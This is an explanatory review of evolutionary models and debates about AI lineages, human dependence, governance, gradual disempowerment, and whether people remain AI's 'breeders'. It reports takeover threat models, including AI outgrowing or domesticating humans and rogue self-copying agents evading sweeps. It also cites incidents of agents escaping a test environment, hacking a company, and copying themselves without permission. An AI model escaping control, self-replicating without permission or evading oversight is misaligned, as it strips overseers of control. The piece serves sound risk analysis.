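The amount of helping that is best for an AI lineage may not be enough for people. Lo and Zhao write the growth rate of the human population as

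g + L[f b − (1 − f)d]

Here g is how fast people would multiply without AI, b is the benefit of helpful activity and d is the harm from self-directed activity. L is AI's influence, which rises as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If L can grow without limit, g eventually hardly matters, and the human population keeps growing only if

f > d/(b + d)

If helpful activity does twice as much good as self-directed activity does harm, more than a third of AI copies must help for people to benefit overall. In the worked example, the helpful share falls below a third once self-repair is more than about 6% as effective as human repair, and reaches zero at 39%. Between those two levels, AI lineages would still do some useful work for people, but the human population would shrink towards zero if AI could outgrow it without human repair.

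A fully dependent AI population can't drive people to zero in this model. As the number of people fell, they would be less able to restore AI systems, so each shared failure would destroy more of the AI population. Fewer AI systems would do less harm to people, whose numbers could then recover. In one simulation with no self-repair, only 20% of copies helped, too few to sustain people as AI spread. The human population fell, the AI population collapsed, people recovered, and then AI began to grow again.

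This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the model lets a population shrink to a tiny fraction of a person and still recover. A real population can die out during a crash, even when its enemy depends on it. In Gause's experiments, *Paramecium* died out although its predator, *Didinium*, needed it for food. The model also makes repair depend on the total number of people. If AI needed only a few million technicians, the rest of humanity could disappear without harming it much.

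### A race between human growth and AI growth

The outcome is less predictable when AI can repair itself but people's ability to repair it grows with their population. A growing population can do more repair, which favours AI giving people more help, which lets the population grow further. A shrinking population can do less repair, which favours less help and can shrink the population further.

Lo and Zhao simulated this with a 10% chance of a shared failure in each AI generation, a 20% penalty for helping and 98% accuracy. A self-directed copy left 1.12 successors in a normal generation and 0.5 after a failure, when it repaired itself. People needed help from at least 32% of copies. With these settings, that many copies help once human repair is about six times as effective as self-repair.

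In 52% of 1,000 simulations that differed only in when failures happened, the share of AI copies that were helpful passed the required level within ten human generations, and the human population kept growing after that. One of these runs had five failures in the first human generation, and the helpful share passed the required level in the fourth. A run that went badly for people had only one early failure. AI multiplied too quickly, the human population began to decline before enough copies were helping, and the helpful share then fell to zero.

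Early failures helped people because they gave the human population time to grow before AI became too influential. The 52% figure comes from one set of assumed values and one starting point, and different ones would give a different figure, so it is not an estimate of humanity's chances.

### How much weight can the model bear?

No one has good measurements of the model's main quantities. The chance of a shared failure is especially uncertain, because there is no record of events that disabled every copy in an AI lineage until someone restored it. Lo and Zhao therefore tested 400,000 combinations of values, with failure rates from 0.1% to 5% and costs from 2% to 50%. With no self-repair and no rewards in normal generations, enough copies helped in only 2.4% of combinations. A reward of 20% of normal earnings raised this to 36.4%.

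These percentages depend on the ranges chosen and are not probabilities of survival. But they suggest that relying on people for repairs would rarely produce enough help by itself, and that regular rewards would matter more.

The weakest assumption may be that copies act independently. The insurance works because some copies help while others concentrate on growth, but copies of one AI model may all behave similarly. If they all have to make the same choice, selection favours either all of them helping or none. In the worked example, every copy would help if self-repair were below about 8% of human repair, and none would above that. Coordination would therefore be better for people while AI was very dependent, but the benefit would end much sooner as self-repair improved.

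Selection could also take longer than the main results assume. In simulations, lineages typically took 12 to 45 human generations after people stopped restricting AI replication to get close to the helpful share that selection favoured. AI could look safely helpful for a long time while its helpful share slowly fell. But agents that understood their situation could change their behaviour immediately, and the model leaves out such planning.

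### Mutualism that depends on governance

Chakraborty is more hopeful that people and AI can form a lasting partnership, but only with the right institutions. Under the proposal, called "conditional mutualism under governance", AI would have some freedom to develop, within limits that people can enforce and with decisions that they can challenge or reverse. Chakraborty argues that obedience is not enough because instructions can be incomplete, people want different things, and an AI system that acts in the physical world may do damage before anyone can correct it.

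Chakraborty's mathematical model scores how well people and AI each supply what the other needs, then averages the two scores. It also includes governance, which restrains conflict and AI development. A simplified simulation compares three levels of governance. In the table, a high coexistence score means people, AI and governance are all doing well with little conflict. A high domination score means AI has gained at people's expense.

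| Governance | Coexistence | Domination | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.991 | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| None | 0.320 | 0.452 | 0.374 |
| Excessive | 0.352 | 0.000 | 0.207 |

Excessive governance prevented domination but held back AI so much that people gained little from it. It also made the system slower to recover after a shock to governance.

Chakraborty then varied the starting levels of AI development and governance. About 52.5% of the starting points led to coexistence, 40.5% to domination by AI and 7% to a lasting arrangement with little benefit. Initial AI development mattered most. When AI was highly developed at the start, it came to dominate across much of the range of initial governance levels, which suggests that institutions may need to be in place before AI becomes very capable.

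The simulation can't show that governance would work, because its equations already assume that governance reduces conflict. Chakraborty also didn't estimate its parameter values from real societies. More fundamentally, the model fixes the strength of the mutual benefit in advance and includes no way for AI to build a substitute for what people supply. It therefore shows how to manage a mutualism but not whether it would last. Lo and Zhao's model is more informative about that.

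Many of Chakraborty's practical proposals would still be useful if the partnership were temporary. They include systems that people can pause or roll back, records that let people contest decisions, and oversight shared among developers, regulators and the public. These measures could help people keep control of the resources they would need to reward helpful AI.

### Losing influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose their influence without any AI system turning against them. Companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI takes over these roles one by one, these institutions lose some of their reasons to respond to what people want.

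Each step toward relying less on humans could seem reasonable. A company that replaces its staff with AI cuts its costs, and a government that taxes AI companies may no longer need much income tax from its citizens. Competition would make it hard for any company or country to hold back. The losses could also reinforce one another, because people with less economic power might find it harder to influence the laws that could protect them.

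In this account, most people could lose their influence while AI systems still depend on people for repairs or electricity, because institutions would no longer need most people. Gradual disempowerment could therefore happen well before AI meets Cotra's standard of self-sufficiency.

Lo and Zhao describe a related process in which people lose the ability to manage without AI. Keeping that ability lowers people's reproductive success in normal times and helps only if AI fails. Suppose it lowers reproductive success by 30%, and each AI generation has a 0.2% chance of a serious failure. If there are 50 AI generations in each human one, the chance of at least one failure in a human generation is about 9.5%. The share of people who would stay independent under selection is that chance divided by the 30% reduction, or about 32%. If AI became ten times more reliable, the share would drop to about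 3%. With fewer people able to manage without AI, people would also be less able to restrict it.

One objection to Kulveit and colleagues is that modern societies already protect many people whose work they don't need. Pensioners and people too ill to work can vote, own property and receive public support. But other people pay for much of that support, and many of them expect to need it themselves or have relatives who need it now. AI agents would not have those reasons to provide support. People who no longer worked could still keep their influence by voting and owning property, as long as governments kept enforcing those rights when they no longer relied on citizens' labour and taxes.

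## Could humans be absorbed by AI systems or kept by them?

People who could no longer earn a living or influence governments might still survive in a world run by AI. They could become part of a larger system that includes AI, much as mitochondria became part of cells (endosymbiosis), or AI agents could look after them as people look after dogs (domestication). Both arrangements have helped some lineages survive for a very long time, though those lineages have usually lost their independence.

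### How two lineages become one

An evolutionary individual is a unit on which natural selection can act as a whole. Such units differ from one another, reproduce and pass on their differences. A honeybee colony is an evolutionary individual because it produces new colonies that resemble it, while a human society isn't because it has no offspring societies. Separate individuals have sometimes merged into a larger one, as when a bacterium began living inside another microbe and became the mitochondrion.

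Rainey (2023) argued in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that people and AI could merge in this sense surprisingly easily. The main requirement is that children inherit the pairing. Each child would only need a device containing a copy of the software that had learned from a parent's use, and the AI would not have to enter human genes. If some pairings then led to more children than others, natural selection would act on the person and the AI together.

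Parents already hand down phones to their children, along with the apps and subscriptions. Rainey thinks a law could make this universal by requiring everyone to have an AI device and to copy its contents to their children's devices. Unlike the hammers that people have long passed on, an AI device can learn from its owner and change its behaviour in response.

Rainey calls an outside arrangement of this kind a scaffold, and illustrates it with an experiment on bacteria. Researchers filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of red and green fluorescent bacteria, a mixture that looked yellow. Every 48 hours they discarded 30 of these communities and started two new ones from samples of each of the others. When they chose which communities to keep at random, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over completely after 35 rounds, but when they kept the ones closest to yellow, the red bacteria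 survived too.

Selection on whole communities therefore saved a weaker competitor, but only while the researchers enforced it. Rainey expects partners in such an arrangement to evolve ways of staying together without help. Mathematical models support this, but the experiment did not test it.

### Which routes create a new individual?

Rainey and Michael Hochberg developed the comparison with complex cells in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025). They imagine a decentralized AI acting as the information centre and coordinating people's memory, behaviour and decisions, while people provide reproduction, energy and bodies. AI would then resemble the cell's nucleus and people its mitochondria. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists early signs, such as AI's influence on whom people date and which jobs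 they get.

The complex cell formed from two lineages that already reproduced independently, whereas people made AI. Rainey and Hochberg acknowledge this large difference. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) asks whether a lineage could create a new part and then merge with it, and describes three ways this might happen with AI.

| Route | What reproduces | New unit of selection? |
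|---|---|---|
| AI persists and people keep updating it | People only | No |
| AI lineages copy themselves and become tied to people | Both, increasingly together | Yes, once the pairing is inherited |
| Children inherit AI from their parents | The pairing | Yes |

Today's large language models broadly fit the first route. They could still affect human evolution by changing which people have children, but no human–AI pairing would reproduce. A borderline case would be institutions letting people have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system. Rainey considers the third route the clearest candidate for a new individual. According to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), the paper sets out conditions for such a change and does not predict it.

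Humans could also be absorbed through companies. Companies compete and differ from one another, but they rarely copy themselves, because training people and transferring a company's structure takes a lot of work. In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Schönfeldt suggests that AI agents could remove this obstacle. If the agents held most of a company's knowledge and routines, its owners could copy the agents and hire new people wherever the copy needed them. Companies that were better at copying themselves this way would spread. Schönfeldt calls these results preliminary, and they come from theory, not from a study of real companies.

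The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* describes a working group that met on 17–18 September 2026 to discuss symbiogenesis, the formation of new kinds of organism by merger. James Evans of the University of Chicago organized it with Benjamin Bratton, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Alice Guan. The participants included biologists, philosophers, computer scientists and a historian of science fiction. Evans called the approach promising, and the group plans a position paper and research on combined human–AI systems. Google, where Agüera y Arcas and Guan work, paid for part of the meeting. As of November, the group had not published the paper, so there were no results to assess.

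### Who would reproduce?

The bacterium *Buchnera* depends on its aphid's survival because it reaches new hosts only through that aphid's young. A human–AI pairing would need a similar link between the AI's spread and the person's children, and current AI products don't have one. Developers often move millions of users to a new model at once, so a child's AI would resemble other children's AIs more than it resembled the parents' old one.

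Breeders use a simple equation that shows why this matters:

R = h²S

S is how far the parents of the next generation exceed the population average in some trait, h² is the share of that difference their offspring inherit, and their product, R, is the resulting change in the average. If the parents exceed the average by 10 points and h² is 0.4, the next generation's average rises by 4 points. If every child receives the same new model, h² is zero for the AI's part of the pairing, so selection on pairings can't change that part. Only personal records and settings would pass from parent to child.

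Schönfeldt's companies have a different problem because they would copy their AI agents but recruit their people from outside, as legumes pick up new bacteria from the soil. Such a company would need workers but would gain no particular advantage if its own workers raised healthy children. It could compete successfully while the human population shrank, as long as enough people were still looking for work.

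Human evolution is also too slow for the origin of complex cells to be a close analogy. If a gene that helped people work with AI gave its carriers 5% more surviving children, it would take about 94 generations, or more than 2,300 years, to spread from 1% of people to half. Nearly all the adapting would therefore happen in AI, laws and habits.

People might come to rely on AI for memory and decisions within a single lifetime. But unlike the bacterium *Buchnera*, which cannot recover the genes it has lost, people could relearn what they had forgotten, at least while someone still knew how to teach it.

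### Who could be replaced, and who would be in charge?

At present the AI is the easier partner to replace, since a person can switch to another company's model in minutes. In Rainey's example of inherited devices, the AI also depends fully on people from the start, while people do not yet depend on it. That puts AI in the position of *Buchnera* and people in the position of the aphid. In the comparison with complex cells, the roles are reversed, so we can't tell from biology which role people would have.

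Humans in the mitochondrion's role would be easier to replace than mitochondria are. Hosts have almost never found another source of the energy that mitochondria supply, but AI already gets its energy from power stations, and robots could take over physical work. Human reproduction would matter only if the success of the combined system of humans and AI were measured partly by the number of people in it. People in that system could end up more like *Hodgkinia*, a bacterium that lost its place in many cicadas when fungi could make the same nutrients.

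Rainey notes that in every known merger of this kind, the parts gave up much of their independence. The 2026 paper warns that people would get no special treatment for having created AI. Whichever part was best at coordinating the whole would tend to take charge. For instance, in companies run largely by AI, managers might hire and keep the people who complied best with the AI's routines. The 2023 paper adds that governments or religious groups could tamper with the software that children inherit.

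Hochberg is more relaxed, and told the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology that such a change need not be threatening, because many past transitions produced more complex and stable forms of life even though the parts lost their autonomy. But those benefits went to the whole, and people would care about losing their independence in a way that the ancestors of mitochondria presumably did not.

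People would probably also go on having separate minds. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) points out that a new unit of selection need not be a new thinking individual. It describes five levels of integration, from using AI as a tool to sharing a single system of memory and thought with it. Using AI to organize information is already common, but nobody has shown that the highest level exists. A person could therefore be part of an evolutionarily successful human–AI individual and still be miserable.

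### Dogs, rabbits and tigers

Comparisons between future people and domestic animals are almost as old as the theory of evolution. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that people would become to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man".

The economist Tyler Cowen offered a more cheerful version in *The canine model of AGI* (Marginal Revolution, 2023). He noted that dogs get food, toys and even advanced surgery from a more intelligent species because that species likes them. People helped friendly dogs breed and tended to put down the nastier ones, so dogs did better by pleasing people than they would have by attacking them.

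Cowen compares AI, rather than humans, to dogs. He argues that chatbots that please their users would spread through recommendations and marketing, so even a very intelligent chatbot might gain more from being liked than from conflict. He asks why people who worry about AI so readily assume that humans and AI have nothing to gain from trading with each other.

To explain how weaker humans might survive, we have to put humans in the dogs' place and AI in ours. Dogs show that a less intelligent species can get a great deal from a more intelligent one without being able to threaten it. But people already had the feelings that dogs came to appeal to, and the model doesn't explain why AI would have similar feelings about people. Cowen also mentions that people spay many of their dogs, so being liked does not give a dog control over its own life.

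Smith (2026), in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, argues that AI will soon be more intelligent than people, who will spend the rest of their lives "sleeping next to a tiger". He draws the comparison after his pet rabbit accidentally bit his finger. The wound needed only ointment and a plaster, but he reflects that a tiger would have killed him. People generally keep pets smaller and weaker than themselves so that they can train them and, if necessary, restrain them.

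The rabbit story is mainly a warning that people can't safely keep AI as a pet. It also implies that AI could keep people fairly safely, and Boudry notes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that Smith has suggested people may end up as AI's pets. But an animal's weakness isn't a reason to keep it, and most people don't own a rabbit even though they could do so safely. People could also build a rival AI or cut off a data centre's power, so an AI that kept them might restrict them more tightly than Smith restricts his rabbit.

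### Why would an AI want to keep people?

AI agents might care about people because developers trained them to. Boudry argues that companies, regulators and customers push for helpful, cooperative AI, so some concern for people could persist in later systems. This is the most promising reason because it does not depend on people remaining useful.

Even so, the agents would have to care about people as they are. People bred wolves' descendants into poodles and pugs, which suit human tastes but could not live as wolves do. An AI that enjoyed cheerful conversation might prefer people it had altered, or simulated people that took fewer resources to run. Anything that satisfied the AI's liking for people could replace them, as tractors replaced horses by doing their work.

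Agents might also keep people out of curiosity, or because they thought it wrong to let humans die out, much as people deliberately protect mountain gorillas. They would not need to keep many. A population of one million would preserve the species and be enough for most scientific purposes, but it would be only one in 8,000 of the people alive today.

### Would this be a good outcome?

Humans would persist if AI agents kept them as pets, but people also care about welfare and freedom. Humans kept this way could live well, just as a well-kept dog is safe from hunger and predators and gets medical care. Some people might accept this if the alternative were extinction or severe poverty. But broiler chickens also persist because people keep them, so an agent's decision to keep humans would not by itself show that it would treat them well.

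Loss of freedom is the larger problem. An owner decides where a dog lives, whether it has puppies and often when it dies. If AI agents made those decisions for people, most people would have good reason to see it as a disaster, even if they lived comfortably. They could understand what they had lost, and they might never be able to regain it.

Some arrangements would be much better than others. AI agents could protect a territory where people governed themselves, had children as they chose and could leave if they wished. People there would still depend on the agents, but more as a small country depends on a powerful ally than as a dog depends on its owner. The danger is that only the agents could change the terms of the arrangement.

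Agents might also change the people. Belyaev's foxes became tame over about forty years of selective breeding. Foxes breed once a year, so the same number of human generations would take around 1,000 years. An AI could try to make people more docile sooner by editing their genes or controlling how they grew up. Later generations might then be content with arrangements that people today would reject, so their contentment would be weak evidence that the outcome was good.

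### For now, people are the breeders

People can avoid living as AI's pets if they keep deciding which AI systems to copy. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that people currently make these decisions. They are responding to Hendrycks's claim that natural selection will favour selfish AI. They accept that AI systems meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but dogs meet them too, and breeders have made many dogs obedient and gentle.

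In their view, the outcome depends on who does the selecting. If nobody chooses, the variants best at surviving and spreading take over, which usually favours selfishness, but if people choose, the result depends on what they want. For example, OpenAI's staff decided what to build and release as GPT-5, which did not come from competition among varied copies that GPT-4 made of itself.

Boudry and Friederich think domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. An army could breed AI systems to kill, as some breeders have produced vicious dogs. They also think companies can compete without making their products more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers and regulators demand safety and a serious accident can ruin an airline.

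This comparison works only if people can see the danger in time. A plane crash is obvious, but an AI system could have a serious flaw that no one notices until the system is in use everywhere. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that modern AI is harder to understand than an aircraft and has many more uses. They reply that breeders worked for thousands of years without knowing about genes, although their crops sometimes turned out to be poisonous.

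### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took up the argument in April 2026 in *Evolvable AI*, which distinguishes two ways AI could evolve. In a breeder scenario, people decide which systems to copy and by what criteria. In an ecosystem scenario, systems copy themselves in open environments, and the ones that spread best become more common without anyone setting the criteria.

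Researchers have evolved programs both by setting the test for survival and by letting programs compete on their own. Genetic algorithms, which date from the 1960s, create many variants of a program and keep those that score best on a test people have chosen. In Tierra, a simulated world, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites and deception evolved among them, although nobody had selected for either.

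The two sides disagree about how to classify newer methods. One of these, the Darwin Gödel Machine, keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model write a modified version and tests the result. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think such methods are moving closer to an ecosystem scenario. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, because people choose the coding tests that determine which agents have offspring.

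Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object to the comparison with domestic animals mainly because breeders and AI developers select for different traits. Breeders have mostly changed traits such as coat colour or milk, which don't affect whether a farmer can control a cow. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, and humans control animals largely because humans are more intelligent. In a passage that Boudry quotes, the three write that selecting for cognitive ability would be "closing the very gap that enables human control".

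Boudry replies that ability and ambition are different. Chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control. He thinks a desire for power would arise only if people programmed it or thousands of generations of blind selection produced it.

The chess example is weaker than it looks because a chess program can only choose moves, while AI agents can write code and use other computers. In a comment on Boudry's later essay *What Does AI Want?*, a reader described a recent incident in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The incident shows that an AI system can escape control while pursuing a task, even if it has no ambitions of its own. It doesn't show that the agents wanted power or had begun to evolve by themselves.

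The two sides also disagree about AI models that anyone can download and modify. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that so many people now copy and select these models that the process looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry compares it to medieval crop breeding, which was also done by many farmers with different aims. He seems right that selection by many people is still breeding. But if any one of them can release a self-copying system, safety depends on the least careful person.

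### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry published a shorter version of his case as a commentary in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had also published *Evolvable AI*. He argues there and in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that evolution will not necessarily make AI selfish, because the result depends on who decides which systems to copy and what they select for. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that the possible harm is too serious to wait for certainty about how near it is.

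They also argued that breeding could go wrong even with people in charge, because developers judge complex AI by its behaviour and may miss rare failures. Suppose a system fails catastrophically once in every 100,000 uses. If developers test it 10,000 times, they have about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. If people then use it a billion times, it will fail about 10,000 times.

Finally, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without anyone explicitly asking them to, and others in which models hacked into computers to do so. They accept that evolution did not produce these abilities. But the ability to copy itself without permission is one of the main things a system would need to leave the breeder scenario.

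Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that excessive caution also does harm. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, prolonged the use of more dangerous fossil fuels. He concedes that a catastrophic and irreversible risk might justify stronger precautions. He also repeats that dog breeders have always judged dogs by their behaviour, as we would judge AI. That is true, but breeders' mistakes spread slowly from one litter to the next, whereas developers can copy a flawed AI model around the world in a day.

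### What both sides accept

Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, and Boudry supports the proposal by Müller and colleagues to ban the release of self-replicating agents. He also thinks someone will probably release one eventually, by accident or on purpose.

They also agree that such agents would be hard to eliminate, because an imperfect attempt would favour those best at evading it. Suppose a billion rogue copies include 1,000 that are unusually evasive. Each sweep removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the evasive ones, and no new copies appear between sweeps. After four sweeps, about 10 ordinary copies and 63 evasive ones are left, so the population would grow back mostly from evasive copies. Agents could evolve even faster if they could borrow the traits they needed. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), the biologist Rob Brooks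 compares this to bacteria that acquire genes for antibiotic resistance from other species.

Boudry still doubts that this would end humanity. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AI helping people hunt down the rest. He also points out that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But that is partly because parasites depend on their hosts, and AI that could run its own power stations would not depend on people. Even a parasite can devastate one host if it has another. Squirrelpox, for example, is devastating to red squirrels because it also lives in grey squirrels.

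People could also stop being AI's breeders even if AI does not evolve blindly. Smith writes that AI is increasingly producing the next version of itself and that people may soon have little part in the process. Boudry and Friederich accept that advanced AI might plan its own development, but set this case aside because it would not be the kind of natural selection that worries Hendrycks. The consequence for people could be much the same, because AI would decide which systems to copy. A ban on self-replicating agents might not prevent this if companies approved each release but left the real choices to AI.

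Regulators would therefore need a way to tell when people were losing control. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios is useful but too vague to enforce without measurable limits. They propose assessing both a model's abilities and the whole system in which it operates, including whether it can replicate and pass on changes.
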